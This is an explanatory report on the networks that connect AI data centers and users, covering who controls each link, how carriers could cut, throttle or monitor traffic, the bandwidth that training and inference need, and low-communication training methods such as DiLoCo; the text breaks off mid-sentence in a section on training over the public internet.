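# Network carriers and interconnects as points of control over AI training and inference

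## How AI data centers are connected and who runs each link

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with a request to produce an answer. Companies set the parameters by training the model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust them until the model's output fits a very large body of text and other data. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both happen in data centers. Training needs a network because the chips continually exchange results, and inference needs one because users are almost always outside the building where the model runs.

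Parts of the networks that connect AI data centers belong to someone other than the AI company, or cross the territory of a state that can give orders to their operators. Carriers, which transport other parties' data over fiber, cable or radio networks they operate, control some of the links, and cloud companies and governments control others. Whoever controls a link can in principle cut it, deliberately slow its traffic (throttling) or monitor the data it carries. Training and inference use different links, controlled by different parties.

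### A model update, from one chip to a second site

Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units). In a common arrangement, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and works on its own portion of the data. At each step, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to change each parameter to reduce the error. The copies have to stay identical, so the GPUs average their gradients before updating their parameters. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers reduce the delay this causes by having the GPUs send one layer's gradients while they are still computing the next layer's.

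GPUs first average their updates within a rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an Atlanta data center where up to 72 GPUs share a rack and communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. An Ethernet network joins the racks so that every GPU on the site can reach every other. Updates may then travel over fiber to a neighboring building. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) lists one type of plug-in optics for buildings about 3 kilometers apart and another for buildings about 10 kilometers apart.

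Up to this point, the data center's operator usually handles the update alone, and no carrier takes part. The operator may be a cloud provider or a landlord rather than the AI developer, which affects who receives a court order. To stop the traffic, an outsider has to get into the building or get the operator to act.

Operators go beyond the campus because they run out of space and electricity. Nokia, which sells the equipment, explains the industry's vocabulary in its post *Scale-across networking*. Scale-up links run a few meters within a rack, scale-out links run across a data center, and scale-across links connect sites tens or hundreds of kilometers apart, potentially thousands. Scale-across is a form of data-center interconnect, the fiber and optical equipment that join separate data centers. It allows multi-site training, in which operators train one model at the same time on chips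 in two or more data centers.

Outside the campus, the company may own or lease the fiber. Dark fiber is installed fiber leased without equipment, so the customer supplies the light and controls the signal. With lit service, the carrier runs the transmission equipment and sells capacity, either as a wavelength (one color of light among many in the same fiber) or as a circuit. This lets the carrier switch off the customer's wavelength from a control room, reduce its capacity, or copy the signal at its own equipment. A dark fiber carrier can cut or unplug the strand, or attach a network tap, a device that copies traffic for inspection. It cannot easily slow the traffic, because it runs no equipment in the path.

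Longer links have more places where someone could interfere. Light fades as it travels through fiber, so long routes need amplifiers. Nokia says these are spaced 50 to 100 kilometers apart, while Meta's engineers expect to need them on links longer than 150 kilometers. The amplifiers sit in huts along the route, and each hut needs land, power and someone with access to it. Brodie Gage of Ciena, another equipment maker, says customers building regional links told the company to avoid such sites "at all costs". They were concerned about real estate and power, not hostile carriers, but a link without huts also has fewer points at which a landowner or utility could shut it off.

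Meta and Gage both describe optical protection switching, which moves the light to a second path when the first fails and can keep a single cut from stopping the update. This helps only if the second fiber runs in a different trench, and it protects against a carrier's deliberate act only if that carrier doesn't control both. Capacity is harder to replace. Meta's engineers write that one pair of sites on the company's AI network is twice the size of the global backbone they had built over ten years. They usually have to lay new fiber to connect such a pair, so an operator that loses the link can't just move the traffic to its ordinary network.

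Outsiders would also find it harder to reroute or read traffic on these links. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), an account of a training cluster spread over several buildings, describes switches that find paths using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Thousands of independent networks exchange routes this way on the public internet, but Meta runs both ends of these links, so a carrier could not divert the traffic by changing its own public routes. Meta also encrypts the traffic with MACsec, a standard for Ethernet links, so a tap would yield scrambled data.

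The effect of losing a link depends on how closely the sites work together. In synchronous training, all the chips wait for the slowest one, and light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through standard fiber. Papavasileiou and colleagues, who work for the fiber maker Corning, simulated two sites training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs. Below 10 kilometers, the chips lost almost no time to communication. At 1,000 kilometers, training on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometers, compared with about 4 times as long on the older, slower A100. The simulation treats each data center as one large GPU and synchronizes the model layer by layer. An operator with distant sites would choose a method that exchanges data less often, so these slowdowns are best read as the effect of distance on a training method that isn't adapted to it.

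The effect of cutting a long link between data centers depends on what the link carries. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometers away, over a dedicated network. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, saying the system runs "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". But Microsoft's technical post describes the network as distributing a range of work, including initial training runs, later refinement and synthetic data production. If the sites do separate jobs, a cut delays some transfers but both sites keep working. If they train one model in lockstep, a cut halts the run until the operator restores the link or continues on fewer chips.

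### A question, from a phone to the model and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone encrypts it and sends it by radio to the user's access provider, the mobile or broadband company that sells the connection. That company can disconnect the subscriber, throttle a particular service or record which services the subscriber contacts. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes access providers as frequently exploited points of control. A government can easily list them, they usually fall under its jurisdiction, and each can identify the domestic and foreign traffic of all its users.

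The access provider is also the hardest link for a user to avoid. CCIA Europe's *How Europe's IP interconnection ecosystem works* (2025) claims that the internet always offers plenty of alternative routes except at the user's own provider. CCIA Europe is a trade association of technology companies, which have long argued with access providers over who should pay for traffic. Both parts of the paper's claim have exceptions. A person with a home line and a mobile contract has two access providers, and in some countries traffic lacks alternative routes at the border.

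If the model runs abroad, the user's question has to leave the country through a national gateway, a facility that carries international traffic and where a state can filter it. Whoever controls a gateway can drop packets, the small units in which networks carry data, or copy them for inspection. Hall and colleagues judge gateways the most effective place to control traffic between a region and the rest of the internet, but ineffective against traffic between users inside the region. A question to a model in the user's own country may therefore never pass through a gateway.

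The user seldom decides which of the two happens. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making language-model services more reliable, documents services in which a developer sends every request to one fixed address and the provider chooses where the model runs, based on spare capacity or load. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock can look up the region afterwards. Cloudflare's Workers AI, which runs models on GPUs across its own network, doesn't specify the region. Because the provider chooses the location, a service with models in several regions can continue after losing the route to one of them.

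The question travels between continents by undersea cable. According to the Hindustan Times, these cables carry 99% of intercontinental internet traffic. Groups of national telecom companies used to finance most of them, but cloud companies increasingly build their own. A cable's operators can switch it off, and a ship's anchor can break it. States near the route also have some control over repairs. Repairs inside the "nine-dash line", which marks China's claim to most of the South China Sea, need approval from Beijing, so officials there could prolong an outage they did not cause.

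At some point the user's question passes from the access provider's network to another company's. WIK's *Competitive conditions on transit and peering markets* distinguishes transit, which is paid carriage to the whole internet, from peering, a direct exchange of traffic between two networks that reaches only those networks and their customers. Many networks peer at an internet exchange, a shared facility where they connect to common switches. CCIA Europe cites a 2021 worldwide study in which 99.998% of peering relationships had no written contract. A network can presumably end such an arrangement just as informally, though the other network can often still reach it through a transit provider.

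A point of presence is a site where a network places equipment to connect with other networks, and its location determines how much of the trip between the user and the data center outside carriers handle. Businesses that rent servers from Google can choose between two tiers that differ in where other networks hand over traffic. On the Premium Tier, according to Google Cloud's *Network Service Tiers overview*, Google announces its addresses through BGP on equal terms at points of presence around the world, which encourages other networks to hand traffic over near the user. On the Standard Tier, it advertises the best routes only near the data center, so transit networks and access providers carry the user's question most of the way.

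Microsoft's network is an example of the first kind. When a user in London calls on a service in Tokyo, the traffic enters Microsoft's network in London, crosses France and the Arabian region on the way to India, and continues to Japan without using the public internet. An outside carrier handles only the first stretch. After that, Microsoft can stop, slow or inspect the packets, though the countries along the route can still gain access to the fiber physically or by law. A single break would probably have little effect on such a network. Google Cloud says its own network has at least three independent paths between any two points so that it can survive a fiber cut.

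Many services place another company's content-delivery network, or CDN, between users and the model. The CDN keeps copies of web pages close to users and screens incoming requests. On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, affected ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare's incident report (2025) attributes the outage to an oversized configuration file that crashed its traffic-directing software. The report also shows that encrypted connections end at Cloudflare's own machines before requests go on to the service. Cloudflare is therefore in a position to read those requests. A CDN can shorten delays, but the remote machines still compute each answer (*Smaller, Smarter, Closer*, 2025).

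The answer then returns to the phone. It follows the same path back on Microsoft's network but may take a different one on the public internet, so a carrier that monitors traffic in one direction can miss traffic in the other.

### How a link goes down and comes back

A party that wants to disable a link can cut it physically, switch off the optical equipment, withdraw routes or filter packets. Someone has to travel to a physical cut to repair it, which typically takes hours on land and days or weeks at sea. An operator that has switched off lasers or amplifiers can usually turn them on again within minutes, if it is willing. To withdraw routes, a network stops announcing certain addresses through BGP. Other networks soon lose the path to those addresses, and announcing them again restores it about as fast. Filtering is the most selective method. A router drops packets that match a rule,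 such as all packets sent to a certain address, and deleting the rule ends the block almost at once.

The first two methods work on any fiber, including a private link between training sites. Route withdrawal and filtering apply mainly to the second journey, where independent networks direct the packets, and their effects can spread beyond the network that uses them. Hall and colleagues recount that in 2008 Pakistan Telecom changed its routes to block YouTube at the government's request. The change leaked to other networks, and YouTube traffic from the entire internet flowed to Pakistan for many hours.

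Throttling works much like filtering, but it limits the speed of traffic instead of blocking it. Users can't easily tell a deliberate limit from congestion, and they may leave a slow service for one that is easier to monitor. Monitoring doesn't interfere with the traffic. An optical splitter sends part of the light to a second device while the rest continues, so the target may not notice.

These recovery times assume that the operator knows what is wrong. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, and the main disruption lasted about three hours, but traffic recovered within minutes once they had tested a good copy of the file. If a carrier chose to cut an AI company's link, the company would know the cause but would depend on the carrier to restore the link.

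For both training and inference, the evidence has to establish who can use each point of control, whether by owning the link or by having legal power over its operator. It also has to show how much harm this would do, since a training run and a chat service need very different things from a network. Finally, it has to show how quickly the target could work around the disruption by using a second fiber, another carrier, a model running elsewhere or a training method that needs less communication between sites.

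## How much bandwidth training and inference need

The harm from a slow or severed link depends on how much data the machines on either side must exchange, and how often. AI companies publish little about this. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that technical reports on large models often leave out how the chips shared the work and what network joined them. So estimates of the traffic between training sites are mostly calculated from assumed models and speeds. For inference, some inputs are measured, but the totals for large numbers of users are still calculated.

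### Two sites training in step

A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so its size is the number of parameters times the bytes per number. At two bytes per number, a common choice, a model with 1 trillion parameters has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits (trillion bits).

The usual method for averaging large gradients is ring all-reduce. The participants form a logical ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it, each adding its own values. They then pass the finished sums around the ring so that each has a complete copy. According to Avesani and colleagues, each participant sends 2(p−1)/p times the gradient's size, where p is the number of participants. With two participants this is the size of the gradient, and with many it approaches twice that. If each site first averages its own chips' gradients, the site counts as one participant, and each of two sites sends 16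 terabits per step.

Let V be the data each site sends per step, B the speed of the link in each direction, and T the time the chips spend computing in each step. The exchange takes V/B. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a performance guide for a programming library used on AI chips, gives the two limits on what happens next. Chips that can compute and communicate at the same time finish a step in no less than the longer of T and V/B. Chips that have to alternate need T + V/B. Compared with a run on an infinitely fast link, the useful speed is therefore

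- min(1, T·B/V) if computing and exchange overlap completely, and
- T/(T + V/B) if they do not overlap at all.

Real runs should fall between these limits. Computation and communication cannot overlap completely, because a chip cannot send a gradient before computing it.

Suppose each step takes 10 seconds of computing. To send 16 terabits in that time, the link has to carry 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction. The table gives the calculated speed at this and other capacities.

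| Link speed, each direction | Time per exchange | Speed with full overlap | Speed with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Tbit/s | 1 second | 100% | 91% |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds | 100% | 50% |
| 160 Gbit/s | 100 seconds | 10% | 9% |
| 16 Gbit/s | 1,000 seconds | 1% | 1% |

If a carrier throttles the 1.6 Tbit/s link to a tenth of its capacity, an overlapped run slows to a tenth of its speed. A run without overlap falls from 50% to 9% of full speed, a smaller loss only because it was already slow. Throttling a 16 Tbit/s link to a tenth would not slow an overlapped run. Spare capacity therefore protects against throttling, but not against the carrier cutting the link.

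The operator can also synchronize the sites less often. If they synchronize every 100 steps, the 16 terabits can be sent over 1,000 seconds, and the average bandwidth needed falls to 16 Gbit/s. The throttled 160 Gbit/s link would then be fast enough even if training paused during each exchange. The pauses would take 100 seconds out of every 1,100, leaving the run at 91% of full speed. However, the two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so this is a different training procedure that may produce a worse model, and only experiments can show whether it does.

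Ordinary internet connections are far below this range. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) with a home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s would take about 5,000 years. The run needs about 235,000 updates, and each would take about 8 days to exchange at 32-bit precision.

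In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. An operator can put the chips that generate answers in one data center and those that adjust the model in another. The main traffic between them is the updated model. Sending the 1-trillion-parameter example model every five minutes would average about 53 Gbit/s. *TensorHub* (2026) measured a setup with the two kinds of chips in separate data centers. When every group of chips fetched the new parameters from the distant site, each GPU waited 7.8 seconds. When one group of two GPUs fetched them and the others copied from it locally, those two waited 2.5 seconds for the long-distance transfer and the others did not wait for it. With local copying, the parameters had to cross between the data centers only once per update, however many chips used them.

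### Distance and delay

More fiber shortens the time needed to send a gradient, but it doesn't reduce propagation delay, the time light takes to travel the route. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, put the round trip between the US coasts at 43.2 milliseconds, excluding equipment delays. In the two-site example, placing the sites 1,000 kilometers apart would add about 10 milliseconds per exchange, or 0.1 percent of the 10 seconds spent computing.

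Delay becomes serious when chips must exchange data many times within a step, as they do in tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among several chips. Avesani and colleagues describe a small 12-layer model in which each layer needs four exchanges and about 9 milliseconds of computing, for a total of 48 exchanges and 108 milliseconds. If the chips were 1,000 kilometers apart and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, they would wait 480 milliseconds for every 108 milliseconds of computing. Training would then run at under a fifth of its normal speed, even with unlimited bandwidth. Such waiting probably also explains the steep slowdowns in the Corning simulation.

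Data parallelism avoids most of the problem because each site holds a whole copy of the model, so the sites exchange only gradients, once per update. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster that spans several buildings. All the GPUs that hold one copy are within a building or part of one, and different copies are in different buildings, because communication between copies tolerates delay better than communication within a copy.

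Patel and colleagues expect delay, not bandwidth, to be the limit in the long run, because permits and trenching make up most of the cost of a route and extra fiber in the same trench is cheap. An Epoch AI analysis of how far training could scale by 2030 assumed that each update would require two trips around an 11,000-kilometer loop between US data centers, which would take 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still include about 240 million updates, and Epoch concluded that electricity would run short first. The two views are compatible because delay sets a minimum time per update, which matters only if developers want updates every fraction of a second.

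Longer links also have more data in transit at any moment, so switches need more memory to hold traffic during congestion. On a 1,000-kilometer link at 1.6 Tbit/s, a sender transmits about 2 gigabytes during one round trip. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) reports that long-haul training traffic needs far more memory than ordinary switches have. When that memory fills, the switches drop packets, the sender has to resend them, and the training step takes longer. *GeoPipe* (2025) adds that fast transfer directly between the memories of distant machines needs a connection that loses no packets. A party on the route might therefore be able to slow a run by dropping a small share of the traffic. This would leave the link's nominal capacity unchanged, so the formulas above would understate the slowdown.

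### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger case. Few places in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts to one campus, so Epoch spreads 23 data centers across the eastern half of the country, near existing gas power plants with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and use data parallelism to train one model of 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. The design is illustrative, and Epoch doesn't expect these particular plants to be available.

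To estimate the bandwidth, Epoch assumes 2,000 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word) and 1.1 billion tokens per update, which makes about 1.8 million updates of 4.8 seconds each. Its target is for each gradient exchange to take no more than 5% of the computing time, or about 250 milliseconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). A 6 Pbit/s link between neighboring sites sends that in 190 milliseconds, and one trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 220. Epoch calls 6 Pbit/s, which is 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, a "mind-boggling amount of bandwidth".

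Epoch estimates that the fiber and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, excluding chips.

#### Testing the assumptions

The number of tokens per update matters most. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves the gradient very little, and Epoch had to extrapolate to estimate that size for a run this large. Epoch's comparison, DeepSeek v3, used at most 63 million tokens per update. At that batch size, the run would need about 32 million updates, with only 0.27 seconds for each. A 220-millisecond exchange would then lengthen the run by about 80% if it did not overlap with computation, and would only just fit if it overlapped completely.

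The design is much less sensitive to link speed. Patel and colleagues considered 1 Pbit/s, a sixth of Epoch's figure, a reasonable bandwidth between regions. At that speed the exchange would take about 1.2 seconds. It would lengthen the run by about 25% if it did not overlap with computation, and not at all if it overlapped completely. Patel and colleagues assumed four bytes per parameter, which would double the volume of data exchanged.

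Epoch also assumes that the operator can coordinate the chips within each site, which may be the harder part. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, runs lasting up to three months become inefficient above 2×10²⁸ arithmetic operations, because moving data starts to take longer than computing. The 10-gigawatt run would use 5×10²⁸ operations.

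Epoch's cost estimate leaves out amplifiers, which Epoch puts at $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or at most $4.8 million. This looks too low for the whole cable. The design has about 120 fiber pairs, and each fiber needs its own amplifiers. With one every 80 kilometers, the cable would need some 14,400, so Epoch's maximum works out to about $330 each. If Epoch's per-kilometer figure applies to each pair, amplifiers would cost $290 million to $580 million. The estimate also omits the optical transceivers that put the signal on the fiber. The ring would need roughly 350,000, which would add $3.5 billion at an assumed $10,000 each. Even with both added, the network comes to around 5% of the construction cost, so Epoch's broader conclusion that a company that can afford such data centers can afford the links between them still holds.

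If a hostile carrier throttled every link in this network to a tenth of its capacity, or 600 Tbit/s, an exchange would take about 1.9 seconds. An overlapped run would lose no speed, and a run without overlap would lose about a quarter of its speed. Epoch sized the links to keep delays small, so they have about 25 times the capacity that a fully overlapped run needs. Because the network is a ring, one cut would leave all 23 sites connected in a line, though the operator would have to reorganize the exchange. Two cuts would split the network in two.

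Epoch expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough electricity, because more sites mean more points of failure and more permits.

### What a million conversations need

English text takes about 4 bytes per token. Assuming a chatbot produces 50 tokens a second, its answer needs 200 bytes a second, or 1.6 kbit/s. A million people receiving answers at once would need 1.6 Gbit/s in total, a thousandth of what the pair of training sites needs.

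Services send much more than the text, however, because they wrap each token, or small group of tokens, in labels and formatting. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, analyzed tests for 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. Streamed answers in those tests took 398 to 440 bytes per token, about a hundred times the text itself. The overhead varies by service. *NetEcho* (2025) found 102 bytes of fixed metadata per packet in DeepSeek's web chatbot, which sent one token per packet, and 264 bytes per group of tokens over DeepSeek's interface for programmers. As *MINT* (2026) points out, counting tokens doesn't show what packets a user will receive.

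Other uses change the sum in different ways:

- **Long documents** are cheap to send. Bouazizi reports 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token, so a document of 100,000 tokens is about half a megabyte, equal to 25 seconds of streamed answer. The cost grows if the user's software sends the whole conversation again with each question.
- **Agents**, which carry out tasks by calling models and other services repeatedly, send more. A personal assistant in the same tests sent about 176 kilobytes and received about 354 for each task. A task took 11.4 seconds on average on an unimpaired network.
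- **Images** run almost entirely toward the user. The request for a picture was less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the response. A picture of 2 megabytes, an assumed size, equals 100 seconds of streamed text.
- **Video** can run either way. A question about a short clip meant uploading about 1.3 megabytes. Live video to the user would be much heavier, and 5 Mbit/s is a plausible rate for it.

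The totals below are calculated for a million simultaneous users. The agent figure includes traffic in both directions, including traffic to services other than the model.

| Use | Per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 1.6 kbit/s | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| Text with the web overhead in *NetEcho* | 42 kbit/s | 42 Gbit/s |
| Text with the overhead reported by Bouazizi | 160–176 kbit/s | 160–176 Gbit/s |
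| Agents, as tested | about 370 kbit/s | about 370 Gbit/s |
| Live video, at an assumed 5 Mbit/s | 5 Mbit/s | 5 Tbit/s |

With overhead included, the two-site training example needs about ten times as much bandwidth as text service, rather than a thousand times as much. Live video service needs more bandwidth than the training example. But service traffic is spread over many routes, and what a carrier can do to any one user depends on that user's data rate.

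For text, this rate is so low that throttling is a weak tool. People read about four words a second, or a little over five tokens. Even with 400 bytes of overhead per token, a 17 kbit/s connection would keep up with a reader. The 3GPP tests give some support for this. On an emulated connection limited to 1 Mbit/s, with long delays and lost packets, streamed chat answers took 46% longer to finish, and the first words came after 1.84 seconds instead of 0.35. A question about an uploaded video took 49.6 seconds instead of 5. The tests changed several conditions at once, so they don't isolate the effect of capacity. But 1 Mbit/s is about 60 times what a text stream needs, so delay and packet loss probably explain most of the slowdown in chat.

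Delay alone also matters more to agents than to readers, because an agent waits for a round trip each time it calls a model or website, and the waits add up. The personal assistant's average task time rose from 11.4 to 24.4 seconds on a connection emulating a distant satellite link.

### Few large links and many small ones

Synchronized training across data centers puts a large, predictable load on a few routes. The operator knows where both ends are and can plan capacity years ahead, and by Epoch's figures that capacity costs little compared with the data centers. A single firm may therefore own the whole path, in which case no carrier can throttle it.

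An inference provider can copy its model to a site closer to its users. Sending the 2-terabyte model over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes about 27 minutes, and the new site can then answer questions without that connection. The inference provider still depends on its users' access providers, though, and can't own all of their networks.

Total inference traffic may still become large. *IEEE 802.11bx* (2026), a paper on future Wi-Fi standards, cites a forecast that inference could make up 25% of wide-area network traffic by 2035. According to another figure it cites, users send 9% of AI traffic, compared with 0.5% of ordinary web traffic. Both figures are second-hand, and the forecast depends on how much of future demand is video.

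If a carrier limited a link to 100 Gbit/s, the two-site training run, which exchanges gradients at every step, would slow to about 6% of its normal speed. A run that synchronized every 100 steps would fit within the limit, since it needs only 16 Gbit/s. The link could also carry some 600,000 text conversations at once, including overhead, so the carrier would have to block that traffic to stop it.

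## Training experiments over slow links

Since 2023, researchers have tested how well models perform after low-communication training, in which sites train separately for many steps and exchange updates only occasionally. Nearly all the experiments below build on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a Google DeepMind method.

### Local steps and an outer update

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide the chips into workers, groups that could each sit at a different site. A round of training goes as follows:

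1. Every worker starts from the same parameters and has its own share of the training data.
2. Each worker trains alone for H steps, with the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that most language models use. Nothing crosses the links between workers.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, called the outer gradient, sums up everything it learned in those H steps.
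4. The workers average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared starting parameters. It has momentum, meaning that each update carries over part of the previous ones.
6. Every worker adopts the result, and the next round begins.

Each exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens once every H steps.

The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight workers, which exchanged updates every 500 steps (H = 500). Results were measured in perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training that used the same computing and data but exchanged updates at every step. A third run spread the same data over eight times as many sequential updates and reached 14.72, so DiLoCo gets somewhat less out of its data than a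 slower run would. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

To simulate a failing network, the team discarded outer gradients at random. A worker whose update was lost kept its own parameters and trained for another H steps. Even when each worker had a 50% chance of missing each exchange and the workers trained on different kinds of text, final perplexity was only 2.1% higher than with perfect communication, though it spiked during training.

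A lasting cut would do more harm than random losses, because the same site would miss every exchange. A single worker training alone reached a perplexity of 16.23, about 8% worse than eight workers training together, and an isolated site would presumably drift toward that result. The run would also lose the site's computing power. In another test, the team changed the number of workers partway through, from four to eight or from eight to four, and both runs ended at about the same quality. Quality depended on the total amount of computing, not on when it was available, which suggests that if a site disappears for a week, the run loses roughly a week of that site's work.

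### Sending the model in fragments

The original method lowers average traffic but not peak traffic. The link sits idle for H steps, and then the chips wait while the entire outer gradient crosses it. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to the method in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*.

First, they divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronized the fragments at different times, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once. With two fragments and 100 local steps between exchanges of each fragment (H = 100), the first is exchanged at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the peak load on the link falls to an eighth.

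Second, the sites continue training while a fragment is in transit and merge the averaged version when it arrives. Delaying the merge by up to ten steps raised the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by less than 0.2%. Third, the sites send the outer gradients as 4-bit numbers, which caused no visible drop in quality.

One paper describes training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with a streamed method that synchronizes each fragment of the model every 100 steps. It lists a training time of 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary data parallelism over the same link and 6.75 hours for either method with unlimited bandwidth. The two models had the same loss. The streamed model scored slightly better on some benchmarks but worse on a set of grade-school science questions (41.9% against 44.2%). The training times appear to be estimates,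 not measurements. The paper also lists 11 terabytes of traffic for the streamed run, which would take about 24 hours to send over a single 1 Gbit/s link, unless that figure is a total across several links.

In the paper's simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, chips spent 95% of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. When communication overlaps with computing, larger models can need less bandwidth, because computing time per step grows faster than the number of parameters to send.

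### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Both versions still require all sites to synchronize at each exchange, so one missing site can hold up the rest. A Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

In their system, each group of chips is a learner, which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A separate program, the synchronizer, holds the shared parameters. It runs on ordinary processors because it only averages and updates them. The team divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. Each transfer can take up to two steps.

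When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, has reported. In most experiments the quorum was one. The synchronizer then waits up to about one step longer for learners that are slightly behind. It averages the fragments it has received, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends the result to every learner it can reach.

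The extra wait produces a better model than ignoring late sites altogether. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips, mixed so that some learners lagged. Requiring all eight learners at every exchange left chips idle 16% of the time. A quorum of one with no extra wait kept them all busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the synchronizer often worked with one learner's fragment at a time. Adding the wait brought the score back up to 37.0.

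#### When a learner drops out

If a learner goes silent, the synchronizer sets its weight to zero and continues. After a short stall, the learner carries on from slightly outdated parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it has to recover:

1. It reconnects and waits for the next fragment, which carries a marker of the synchronizer's progress.
2. It asks a healthy learner for a copy of its parameters and optimizer state, about three times the size of the model. The healthy learner sends them once it has reached the same marker.
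3. It stores the fragments that arrive during the transfer, applies them afterwards and rejoins.

If the transfer takes more than 24 steps, the other learners have to wait, so that the returning one isn't too far out of date.

The team simulated hardware failures at a rate of one per chip per year. With 1.2 million chips, that is a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its chip time on useful training steps. The share was 58% for conventional training that drops the failed chips and regroups, and 27% without regrouping. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these failures on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for conventional training with no failures.

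These were chip failures, not link failures. The team lists tolerance of an unstable network as one of its aims, and a cut link would affect the synchronizer much as a crashed learner would. But the synchronizer is split into parts, one per learner, which have to combine their results. The bandwidth calculation assumes that this traffic runs between data centers, so each part probably sits near its learner. A cut would then isolate part of the synchronizer too, which the simulations don't test because they keep the synchronizer running throughout.

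#### Bandwidth, and a run across the United States

The team calculated the link speeds, in Gbit/s, needed for chips to spend 95% of their time computing while training a 5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | 2 data centers, 1-second steps | 8 data centers, 1-second steps | 2 data centers, 5-second steps | 8 data centers, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 113 | 198 | 23 | 40 |
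| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit messages | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the saving. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 80 gigabits. One twenty-fourth of that is 3.3 gigabits, and sending it in two seconds requires about 1.7 Gbit/s, close to the calculated 1.9 Gbit/s.

In the earlier example of two sites training a 1-trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps, the same schedule would need about 33 Gbit/s instead of 1.6 Tbit/s, or about 8 Gbit/s with 4-bit messages. A carrier that throttled the link to 100 Gbit/s would cripple the tightly synchronized run but would not slow this one. However, four bits seem to be near the lower limit for this design, since two-bit messages raised the loss by 32% and one-bit messages by 83%.

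Google's team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States, at about the speed the learners reached in a single data center. Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, since nobody would launch a large data-parallel run without reserving bandwidth for it. Still, the result shows that the method works on whatever capacity is available, without reserved bandwidth.

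The team compared quality separately, on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The method matched data parallelism on text, with averages of 68.0 and 67.8 at the largest size. On images it scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower across the three sizes. Quality was also slightly lower with 16 learners than with eight.

### Training over the public internet

The Google experiments ran on one company's machines, but smaller groups have used similar methods to train models on computers with many different owners, connected over the ordinary internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model as the first globally trained language model of that size. Up to 14 groups of eight GPUs exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 training steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) puts each of these exchanges at about 8.3 minutes, after 38 minutes of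 computing, so the GPUs were computing 82% of the time.

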